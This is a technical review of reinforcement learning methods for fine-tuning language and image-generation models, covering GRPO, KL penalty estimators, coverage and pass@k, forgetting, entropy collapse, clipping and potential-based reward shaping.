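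Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes solutions the base model can already produce easier to find but doesn't create new ones. The base model solved 23 of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the tuned model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the tuned model 20, including one the base model hadn't solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the tuned model's solutions, although the team checked this on only two problems. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k at every $k$.

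The formula for the target distribution supports only part of this conclusion. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the target multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$, so its coverage is never lower than the base model's, on any problem or at any $k$. For example, at β = 0.1, if the base model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, the target solves it 96% of the time.

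Any loss of coverage must come from the training process. If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, more than 99% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one, and those groups contribute nothing to the update. But updates for other problems still change the shared parameters and can make the rare solution less likely.

*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) makes the stronger claim that standard methods are fundamentally unable to bring rare correct answers into use. It infers this from a theorem that any correct answer above a certain probability after training was already above it before. But the theorem assumes that this threshold is so low that training cannot detect answers below it. In the example above, the target makes every correct answer nearly 1,000 times more probable, so the limit comes from the number of answers sampled during training, not from the target.

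Yue and colleagues have received two kinds of reply. The first is that their runs were too short, as *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues. It reports that prolonged training on varied tasks solved some problems that the base model failed to solve at any number of attempts tested. Longer training alone is unlikely to explain this result, since coverage fell with further training in the table above. *ProRL* also used a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model.

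*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can go beyond the base model with a curriculum, a plan for which problems to train on and when. A curriculum could do this by making the first success more likely. If practice on easier problems raises the chance of solving a hard one from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, about 8% of groups of eight answers will contain a correct one, which GRPO can reinforce.

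Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. No finite number of failures proves that the base model could never have found a solution. But if the success rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2, then for a user the model has, in practice, gained a new ability.

### Capable and weak base models

If the loss of coverage comes from training dynamics, a KL penalty might prevent it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies when the penalty works, using a task in which a model must find a path through a network of nodes. The prompt gives a start and a target, and the model writes one node at a time. A path earns a reward of 1 if every step is valid and it reaches the target, and 0 otherwise. The proofs assume that the model's choice of next node depends only on the current node and the target.

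Without a penalty, the policy gradient pushes the probability of wrong steps towards zero. Wang and colleagues prove that diversity then keeps falling on average, even when every path is correct. The cause is the kind of random drift that Huang and colleagues found. The theorem covers rewards without a baseline, but in GRPO, which uses one, this source of drift disappears once every answer in a group is correct.

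With a penalty of strength λ, the probability $q(k)$ of moving to node $k$ settles either at zero or in proportion to

$$q_{\text{base}}(k)\,\exp\!\big(p(k)/\lambda\big),$$

where $p(k)$ is the chance that the step belongs to a valid path under the current policy. This is the exponential reweighting of the target distribution, applied to single steps.

Suppose the penalty is λ = 0.2, valid steps always lead to the target and invalid ones never do. If a capable base model gives two valid steps probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and an invalid step 0.1, the trained probabilities are about 0.56, 0.44 and 0.001. The trained model almost always takes a valid step and still uses both valid steps. If a weak base model gives the only valid step a probability of 0.001, training raises it to just 0.13. With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.1, it would reach 0.96. A penalty that preserves useful variety in a capable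 model can therefore severely limit what a weak one learns.

The team tested the theory on a one-layer Transformer and a network of 100 nodes. Without a penalty, training accuracy reached 100%, but the model ended up with one path for each pair of nodes, and its accuracy on unseen pairs began to fall. Stronger penalties kept more paths but lowered training accuracy. Further supervised training on the original examples reduced test accuracy throughout, consistent with Kirk and colleagues' finding. All the models compared started from the same base model, so only the formula supports the claim about weak base models.

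### KL penalties in larger models

Experiments on larger language models give conflicting results on how the penalty affects coverage. Yue and colleagues found that a penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but gave a much lower pass@128 than no penalty. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, found that a penalty with β = 0.1 largely preserved coverage. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step, so the model gets no credit for lucky guesses.

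Without the penalty, the base model solved more problems than the GRPO-trained model by the time each had 16 attempts per problem. GRPO had made many medium and hard problems easy, but left others without a single correct proof in the same number of samples. With the penalty, fewer problems became easier, and only three were left without a correct proof. One possible reason for the different results, according to the theory, is that the Lean model had already trained on formal proofs, while the general model in the test by Yue and colleagues started at about 10% accuracy. But the penalties also differed by a factor of 100, so we can't tell from these two tests which difference mattered.

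Kruszewski and colleagues also propose α-DPG, a method that trains towards the base model's distribution with all the wrong answers removed. If $p(y)$ is the probability of an answer in this target and $\pi(y)$ its probability under the policy, a correct answer gets the score

$$\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,$$

with a cap of 10, and a wrong answer gets −1. Suppose two proofs each have a target probability of 0.1, but the policy gives one 0.4 and the other 0.01. At α = 0.25 their scores are −0.65 and 4.62, so training favours the neglected proof. At α = 0.999 both scores are almost zero, and only correctness matters.

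In the experiments, α = 0.25 gave the highest pass@256 of the methods compared and a higher pass@1 than before training. At α = 0.999, the method behaved much like GRPO. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of coverage to the mode-seeking property of reverse KL, but acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effect of different optima from the effect of different optimisation paths.

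*SAGE* keeps the reverse-KL penalty but changes the reference distribution. Its main version multiplies the reference probability by $1+\gamma(H-\tau)$ whenever the entropy $H$ of the next token exceeds a threshold τ, on the idea that high entropy often marks a point where the reasoning could branch. If the factor is 1.1 at ten such points, the whole answer's weight in the target is multiplied by about 2.6. The factor applies to wrong answers too, so the reward is still needed to separate them from correct ones.

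Lee and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of competition problems. In the table, "Before RL" refers to the model after a short supervised stage, and the figures are average percentages.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 22.7 | 70.8 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 26.6 | 71.4 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 25.8 | 70.1 |
| GRPO with forward-KL penalty | 26.5 | 72.7 |
| SAGE, main version | 28.4 | 72.9 |

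With the penalty, GRPO raised accuracy without reducing coverage on average. Removing the penalty raised the training reward but lowered both test scores, which suggests overfitting to the training problems. These differences are small, though. On AIME, for instance, pass@256 rose from 39.3% to 40.7% with GRPO, but the standard deviation across random seeds was 2.5 points. On a model that had already learned long reasoning by distillation, average pass@64 fell from 77.8% to 77.1% with GRPO and to 77.4% with SAGE.

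Lee and colleagues also gave the models trained on mathematics logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model trained with standard GRPO scored below the one trained with SAGE at every number of attempts. This compares the two trained models with each other, so it doesn't show whether GRPO made the original model worse at these puzzles.

### Forgetting abilities that the reward does not test

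Training on one task can damage performance on others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They measured the language model's forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

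In one study, researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new-task and old-task performance under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks hardly changed as the model improved on the new one. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more on the old ones, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

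To look for the cause, the team took a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, trained it further on the digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as correct, so many different policies could score perfectly.

Forgetting followed a single curve for both training methods when plotted against $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, measured on the new task. A quadratic in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse divergence explained 93%, and measures of change in the network's weights explained at most 58%. In language models, the first divergence explained 71%.

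The team then ran supervised training on correct labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original network's predictions. For example, if the network originally called an image "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% and an odd digit 20%, the new labels are "4" 75% of the time and "8" 25%. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as the reinforcement learning itself. So forgetting seems to depend more on the distribution a model learns than on the algorithm used to train it.

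Reinforcement learning may stay closer to the original model because it trains on the model's own samples, or because it also makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these explanations separately on the chemistry task. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that made wrong answers less likely but used outside data behaved like supervised fine-tuning. This result contradicts Lai and colleagues (2025), who, according to Shenfeld and colleagues, attribute the effect to the use of wrong answers.

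The experiments also provide evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes only a few weights. Few weights changed because the low-precision number format rounded small updates away. At higher precision, the changes were no longer limited to a few weights, and performance was the same.

The theory behind the paper's title is less secure. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient methods converge to the perfectly accurate policy with the lowest $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The proof treats training as alternating between selecting correct answers and fitting the policy to them exactly. Ordinary gradient steps can behave differently. In the earlier example with two equally rewarded correct answers, they widened a 3:2 ratio to nearly 5:1. This gives a KL divergence of about 0.76, compared with 0.64 for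 an equally accurate policy that keeps the original ratio. A supervised policy that puts probability 0.99 on the less common correct answer has a divergence of 1.54. In this case, reinforcement learning stays fairly close to the original policy but doesn't find the closest policy with the same accuracy.

The theorem also minimises a different divergence from the one that best predicted forgetting, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. That divergence becomes infinite if the policy can no longer give some answer that the original model could, so it can't be used to rank perfectly accurate policies that have removed wrong answers.

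Shenfeld and colleagues don't explain why a larger shift on the new task should damage earlier abilities, and they leave open whether the relationship holds for much larger models.

Stable scores on old tasks don't rule out a loss of coverage, because benchmarks usually score one answer per question. If a model can no longer solve problems that it used to solve 1% of the time, its accuracy on them falls by only one percentage point, but its pass@256 (the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct) falls from 92% to zero.

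## Stability of the training run

A training run is stable if its reward rises without sudden falls, each update changes the policy by a limited amount, and a repeat with another random seed gives a similar result. Training logs are enough to check all three, without judging output quality. Evidence on how results vary between seeds is scarce because repeating a large run is expensive. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, averaged their final scores over three seeds, which is too few to estimate how often a set-up fails.

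Stability and diversity are different properties. Suppose a prompt asks for a cat's name and any real name earns a reward of 1. In three runs with different seeds, the reward climbs smoothly from 0.7 to 1.0, and no update moves a probability by more than a few per cent. All three models end up answering "Luna" every time, so the training was stable but the answers have no diversity. Instability can also increase diversity. For example, a bad update that turned the answers into random letters would sharply lower the reward but make the answers more varied.

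### Noisy gradients and old samples

Each update relies on a small sample. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer, and another 38% contain exactly one, whose advantage is 2.65. The same problem can therefore, by chance, affect the update strongly or not at all. Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise, but halving it takes four times as many samples.

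Reusing samples from an old policy adds another source of error. The exact correction weights each answer by the product of its tokens' probability ratios between the new and old policies. If 100 tokens each have a ratio of 1.02, the product is 7.2, so a few answers can dominate an update. Implementations usually weight each token separately, which reduces the noise but makes the correction inexact.

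Clipping limits this reuse only after a probability ratio has moved away from 1. Every ratio is 1 at the first update on fresh samples, so clipping can't restrain that update if the step is too large. Clipping may also matter less than is commonly thought. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) removed it from GRPO while making only a few updates per batch, and training remained stable.

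### Errors in the KL penalty

The KL divergence between two language models is an average over all possible texts, so training estimates it from samples. For a sampled token, let $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The common estimators are

$$K_1 = -\log r, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac12 (\log r)^2, \qquad K_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

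Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The true divergence is 0.193. $K_1$ is 0.47 for the likely token and −0.92 for the unlikely one, which averages to 0.193 under the policy. $K_3$ is 0.10 and 0.58, with the same average and about a third of the spread. $K_2$ averages 0.172, which is slightly too low.

A good estimate of the divergence doesn't guarantee a good gradient, as Tang and Munos (2025) warn in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. The parameters affect both the estimate itself and which tokens the policy samples, so the full gradient has two parts:

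$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[K] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta K] + \mathbb{E}[K\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta].$$

Adding $K$ to the loss and differentiating it gives only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta K]$, while subtracting $K$ from the reward gives only $\mathbb{E}[K\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$. For $K_1$, the first expectation is zero, so the second is the whole gradient. In the two-token example, the true gradient with respect to the log-odds of the likely token is 0.22. The table compares this with the gradient from each set-up and with what Shah and colleagues observed in training.

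| Estimator and place | Gradient in the example | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | 0.22 | stable |
| $K_1$ in the loss | 0.00 | unstable |
| $K_3$ in the reward | −0.08 | collapse |
| $K_3$ in the loss | 0.30 | stable |

Putting $K_3$ in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign here, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model. If $K_3$ is in the loss instead, the gradient at each token is that of the forward KL divergence, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives. The paper shows that $K_2$ in the loss gives the correct reverse-KL gradient for a single token, even though its value is wrong. Over a whole text, a token-by-token loss still omits the effect of early tokens on later ones.

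GRPO usually uses the $K_3$ estimator of the KL divergence in the loss as its penalty. Many language-model runs described as using a reverse-KL penalty therefore do not follow the reverse-KL gradient, and the exponential formula for their target distribution is only approximate. Flow models do not need to estimate the divergence from samples at each denoising step, because the divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula.

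Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, using fresh samples for every update and β values from 0.05 to 1. With $K_3$ in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β. With $K_1$ in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, and Qwen was unstable at β = 1. (The paper's text and figure caption conflict for Qwen at β = 0.1.) Since this version of the penalty averages to zero, it should only add noise, which the team suggests caused the instability.

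Both stable versions trained well, but $K_1$ in the reward, which has the correct gradient, scored higher than $K_3$ in the loss. At β = 0.05, its relative gains for Qwen were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama they were 16% and 4%. Some of the difference may arise because the same β doesn't restrain the policy equally in both versions. $K_3$ in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference model by forward KL, and lower β values generally gave better scores. Comparing the two versions at equal drift from the reference model would be a fairer test.

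In *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) reduce the noise by computing the exact divergence over all possible next tokens at each position in a sampled text. In the two-token example, their estimator would give 0.193 every time. They also derive an unbiased estimator of the divergence's gradient.

### Ratios that escape clipping in flow models

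In a flow model, clipping can fail because the probability ratios behave differently at different denoising steps. Let $s_t$ be the standard deviation of the noise added at a step, $z$ the noise actually drawn, and $\Delta\mu$ the old policy's mean minus the new one's. The log-ratio is then

$$\log \rho_t = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2s_t^2} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot z}{s_t}.$$

The first term is never positive, and its magnitude grows quickly when the noise is small. When an update moves the mean by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, 46% of ratios are above 1, compared with only 16% when it moves the mean by two standard deviations.

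Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GRPO-Guard* that good images rarely reach the upper clipping limit, so clipping rarely stops training from reinforcing them further. When they measured the ratios in Flow-GRPO, none exceeded the upper limit at any step. Many fell below the lower limit, all at the last of the eight denoising steps.

The formula shows that the average logarithm of the ratio is negative, but the paper wrongly infers from this that the average ratio is below 1. An exact probability ratio always averages 1 over the old policy's samples, so the formula implies only that a typical ratio is below 1. The average log-ratio is also negative in language models, so the shift isn't specific to Gaussians.

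GRPO-Guard corrects the ratios by adding back the average shift and multiplying by the noise level:

$$\log \hat\rho_t = s_t\left(\log\rho_t + \frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2s_t^2}\right) = -\Delta\mu\cdot z.$$

The corrected quantity is centred on zero, and its spread no longer depends directly on the noise level, so a single clipping range can work at every step. It is no longer a true probability ratio, but the ratios in these runs stay within about 0.001 of 1, so the distortion is small.

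GRPO-Guard also divides each step's loss by the step size, to stop a few denoising steps from dominating the update. The gradient's size varied about 20-fold across steps in Flow-GRPO and about 2.5-fold in GRPO-Guard.

The table compares the original methods with GRPO-Guard after the same number of training steps, without a KL penalty. The original method is Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and DanceGRPO, a similar method that uses constant noise, for FLUX.1-dev. The held-out score is the average of three image scorers, scaled so that the pretrained model scores 1.

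| Model and reward | Training reward, original | Training reward, GRPO-Guard | Held-out, original | Held-out, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5, text in images | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX, text in images | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard reached nearly the same training reward with less overoptimisation. In comparisons of 100 image pairs per task, people also preferred its results on GenEval and text rendering, both for image quality and overall. But on GenEval, Stable Diffusion 3.5 still ended 11% below its starting quality. The team acknowledges that better clipping can't correct a flawed reward.

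In an ablation on text rendering, just centring the ratios prevented much of the decline in held-out quality. Equalising their spread as well helped further but slightly slowed the rise of the training reward. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, GRPO-Guard also used a third of Flow-GRPO's learning rate. The two methods' gradients have different scales, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but smaller updates could account for some of GRPO-Guard's benefit.

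### Early loss of entropy

An early fall in policy entropy also weakens training, because GRPO learns little from samples that are all alike. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance. After 800 updates, both figures were above 90%.

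The team fitted the relation between validation score $R$ and entropy $H$ with

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. At zero entropy, $e^H = 1$ and the score is $b - a$. For instance, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.6$, the score is 0.33 at an entropy of 1, 0.44 at 0.5 and 0.50 at zero. If the relation holds, no amount of further training takes this model past 0.50, and the early part of a run is enough to predict the ceiling.

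Entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that are already likely. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. Raising the likely token's probability to 0.95 lowers the entropy to 0.20, whereas raising the rare token's to 0.2 increases it to 0.50. Cui and colleagues derive the general rule that entropy falls when a token's log-probability and its advantage have a positive covariance. In their runs, the covariance stayed mostly positive.

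The fitted curve doesn't show that a model must lose entropy to improve. Score and entropy both change quickly and then level off, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither caused the other.

Jin and colleagues tested the relation by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with entropy held near its starting level, using an entropy bonus that grew whenever entropy fell below a threshold. According to the formula, the score should have stayed nearly constant, but accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition kept rising and ended above that of the run without the bonus. The ceiling therefore applies, at most, to runs in which nothing controls entropy.

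The relation between entropy and accuracy also depended on the task. During training on mathematics, the rank correlation was −0.89 on programming problems but +0.63 on instruction following, so a single fixed trade-off between entropy and reward can't account for both.

### Clipping, reuse and training data

Jin and colleagues also varied the clipping limits, the number of updates per batch and the training problems. The table gives the final entropy and the average results on five mathematics benchmarks. The clipping variants follow the standard run with four updates, which lets ratios move by 0.2 in either direction.

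| Training | Final entropy | pass@1 (%) | pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Ratios can rise by 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Ratios can fall by 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Ratios can fall by only 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
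| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |
| One update, 616 similar problems | 0.024 | 45.1 | 69.6 |

The upper clipping limit mostly restrains rare tokens. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches the limit, because its probability would have to be 1.08. Raising the limit therefore lets rare tokens in successful answers gain more probability. A tighter lower limit keeps unlikely tokens in bad answers from losing as much. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* reaches the same conclusion about both limits and recommends tighter clipping on the low side to prevent entropy collapse.

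Making more updates per batch amplified the effect of clipping on entropy, which fell faster under the standard clipping limits and rose faster under the higher upper limit. The extra updates also raised the training reward, but on the test problems pass@1 rose by less than one percentage point and pass@64 fell by three.

Training on fewer problems also lowered entropy. To vary diversity separately from size, the team compared random subsets with subsets drawn from the largest clusters of similar problems. The clustered subsets usually gave slightly lower entropy, but the number of problems had a much larger effect. Training on 616 similar problems instead of about 17,000 lowered pass@64 by almost five points but did not reduce pass@1.

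Across the trained models in the table, entropy differs more than 30-fold while pass@1 differs by three points. Pass@64 reflects low entropy more clearly. Low entropy is also associated with overconfidence, because training raised the probabilities of both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them.

### Fixes and the final reward

Cui and colleagues propose two ways to slow the loss of entropy. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a small random selection of tokens with high covariance between log-probability and advantage. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens where this covariance is highest. The *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, a training library, lists average scores for Qwen2.5-32B of 45.8 with GRPO, 47.2 with a higher upper clipping limit, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. On AIME 2024, KL-Cov raised the score from 21.8 to 36.8. The average gain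 from these methods on a 7-billion-parameter model was only 2 points.

Jin and colleagues found no such gain in pass@1 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Clip-Cov matched the standard run's 45.0% and KL-Cov scored 43.5%, although their pass@64 scores were 4.6 and 3.2 points higher than the standard run's. Choosing tokens by covariance may not be necessary. Removing the gradient from the same share of tokens, chosen at random from those with positive advantages, gave a pass@1 of 44.9% and a pass@64 of 73.1%.

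The paper's own method adjusts the weight of tokens with positive advantages to hold entropy near a target. It reached 45.7% and 73.2%, modest gains over the standard run on both measures. Dropping the positive-advantage tokens kept entropy high but lowered pass@1 to 42.7%, so high entropy is not sufficient by itself.

A KL penalty mostly slows training when the samples are fresh. Shah and colleagues got the best results without one in a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. In the *GRPO-Guard* supplement, a penalty of 0.04 greatly slowed Flow-GRPO on text rendering. With the same penalty, GRPO-Guard trained faster than Flow-GRPO and had higher held-out quality. However, Flow-GRPO's results on GenEval showed that a slower run does not always end with a lower score.

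The penalty is more useful when samples come from an older version of the policy. This often happens in large training systems, which generate answers on separate machines while the policy keeps changing. Shah and colleagues simulated this delay on Countdown, a number puzzle, with settings of 5, 10 and 20. Training became unstable without a penalty, but a β of 0.005 was enough to keep it stable with $K_1$ in the reward or $K_3$ in the loss. Here the penalty improved the final result by preventing the run from failing.

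## What a reward at every step changes and what it leaves unchanged

Some of the noise in training comes from giving a whole output a single score. Dense rewards score the steps separately, and the argument for them has four premises:

1. A terminal reward gives the good and bad steps in an output the same credit.
2. Crediting steps separately makes the gradient estimate less noisy.
3. Less noise allows steadier updates.
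4. Steadier updates reach a given reward with less damage to what the reference model could already do.

Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, illustrate the equal credit with two images generated from the same prompt. At each denoising step, they score a prediction of the finished image. Both images' scores drop partway through, then recover and finish at about 0.90. Flow-GRPO would reinforce the steps that caused the drops as strongly as the steps that repaired them. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DENSEGRPO*, similarly object that the final score reflects all the steps together, not the contribution of any one.

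The steps also do different work. According to Savani and colleagues, the strength of the image relative to the noise, for a pattern of spatial frequency $k$, is

$$\left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2\frac{1}{|k|^{\alpha}}.$$

Denoising runs from $t = 1$ to $t = 0$. With $\alpha = 2$, a coarse pattern with $k = 1$ becomes as strong as the noise at $t = 0.5$, but a pattern ten times finer, with $k = 10$, does so only at $t \approx 0.09$, so the layout appears before the details. A terminal reward gives the step that places a car the same credit as the step that sharpens its edges.

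Giving every step in an output equal credit mainly adds noise rather than systematic error, because averaging over many outputs largely recovers the differences between steps. Suppose an early step that gives the car the wrong colour lowers the average final score from 0.8 to 0.7, because later steps don't always repair it. Outputs containing this step then get less credit on average, and with enough samples training makes the step rarer. If later steps always repair the colour, the early step doesn't lower the final score, so the objective doesn't penalise it.

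Separate credit reduces that noise only if the intermediate scores are good enough. A direct test would measure how much gradient estimates from the same samples vary with and without separate credit. If they varied just as much with it, the second premise would be false.

Lower noise may also fail to make updates steadier, because training can be unstable for other reasons. For instance, a KL penalty whose gradient has the wrong sign pushes the policy away from the reference model, however precise the reward is. Savani and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO diverged when a large vision-language model supplied the reward, while their stepwise version trained stably. This result fits the premise but doesn't show that lower gradient noise caused the stability.

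Testing the claim about damage requires comparing models at equal reward, because after the same number of updates, a method that learns faster may produce a model with both higher reward and less diversity. If models trained with dense and terminal rewards had the same diversity and held-out quality at the same reward, the fourth premise would be false even if the other three were true. If the reward is flawed, faster learning could also cause overoptimisation sooner.

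### Adding up gains or scores

Two runs can take different paths to the same final score. The table lists their intermediate scores, starting with the score before the first step.

| | Scores | Step gains | Sum of gains | Sum of scores after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Run 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

A step's gain is the score after it minus the score before it. The gains always add up to the last score minus the first, so the two runs have the same total gain. Adding up the scores themselves changes the objective, because Run 2 then gets a higher total even though both finished outputs are equally good.

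Training on the total can even favour a worse output. A run with scores of 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 has a much higher total than the other two, but it finishes at 0.8 instead of 0.9. Savani and colleagues avoid training on the raw scores because it would favour high-scoring predictions along the way over a high-scoring final image.

### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide learning. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) describes an earlier experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point.

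Suppose every move has a reward of −1 and a move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. One move forward and one move back then give a total of 3 − 2 = 1, and the cyclist can repeat them forever. If a move away from the goal also subtracts 3, the same two moves total −2 and the cyclist has no reason to circle.

Ng and colleagues generalise this idea with a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

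$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is a discount that can make later rewards count less. Over a run of $N$ steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k\big(r_k + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Here $U$ is the run's return without shaping, the discounted sum of its original rewards. The policy can't affect the starting state $s_0$, so $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't affect which policy is best. But the policy can affect the final state $s_N$, so $\Phi(s_N)$ can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) therefore requires the potential to be zero wherever a run ends.

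One of Grześ's examples has two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 1, shaping brings the total reward to 1,000 for the first and 110 for the second, which reverses the correct preference. Leaving out the shaping reward for the last step doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the two endings can also have unequal potentials.

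The condition also applies when a run stops early. If a language model reaches its length limit with a half-finished proof whose potential is 0.8, the last shaping reward has to subtract that 0.8. Otherwise the policy can earn a reward for proofs it never finishes.

The original paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, also shows that any extra reward that is not potential-based may lead to a worse policy, unless one makes further assumptions about the decision process. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that potential-based terms remain the only safe additions even if the guarantee has to cover far fewer kinds of state transition. Neither result means that every other bonus does harm in every task.

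Step gains satisfy the end condition if the potential is the intermediate score during the run and zero for the finished output, with γ = 1. In Run 1, the first two shaping rewards are 0.3 and −0.1. The last is 0 − 0.4, and adding the terminal reward of 0.9 gives 0.5. The resulting rewards of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5 are the step gains in the table, so replacing a terminal reward with step gains is a form of potential-based shaping.

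Ng and colleagues' theorem covers expected reward without a KL penalty, but the same cancellation occurs with one. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, shaping subtracts $\Phi(s_0)$ from every run's return and leaves the KL penalty unchanged. Every policy's objective therefore falls by the average of $\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for all policies if they start from the same prompts and the same distribution of noise. ELEGANT also trains the starting noise, so it would need a potential that has the same value for every starting noise.

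### Future gains and immediate gains

The total reward doesn't determine how much credit each step gets. One option is to credit a step with its own gain and all later ones. If $v_k$ is the intermediate score after $k$ steps and $R$ is the terminal reward, the credit for the next step is

$$\sum_{j=k+1}^{N}(v_j - v_{j-1}) = R - v_k.$$

This is the terminal reward minus a baseline. The score $v_k$ depends on the state before the step but not on the action that the policy then samples, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged:

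$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[v_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_k)\big] = v_k\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s_k) = 0.$$

For images, an integral replaces the sum. In Run 1, the three steps get credits of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5, and in Run 2 they get 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. These credits differ from those under a terminal reward, but the gradient averaged over many samples is the same before clipping and normalisation.

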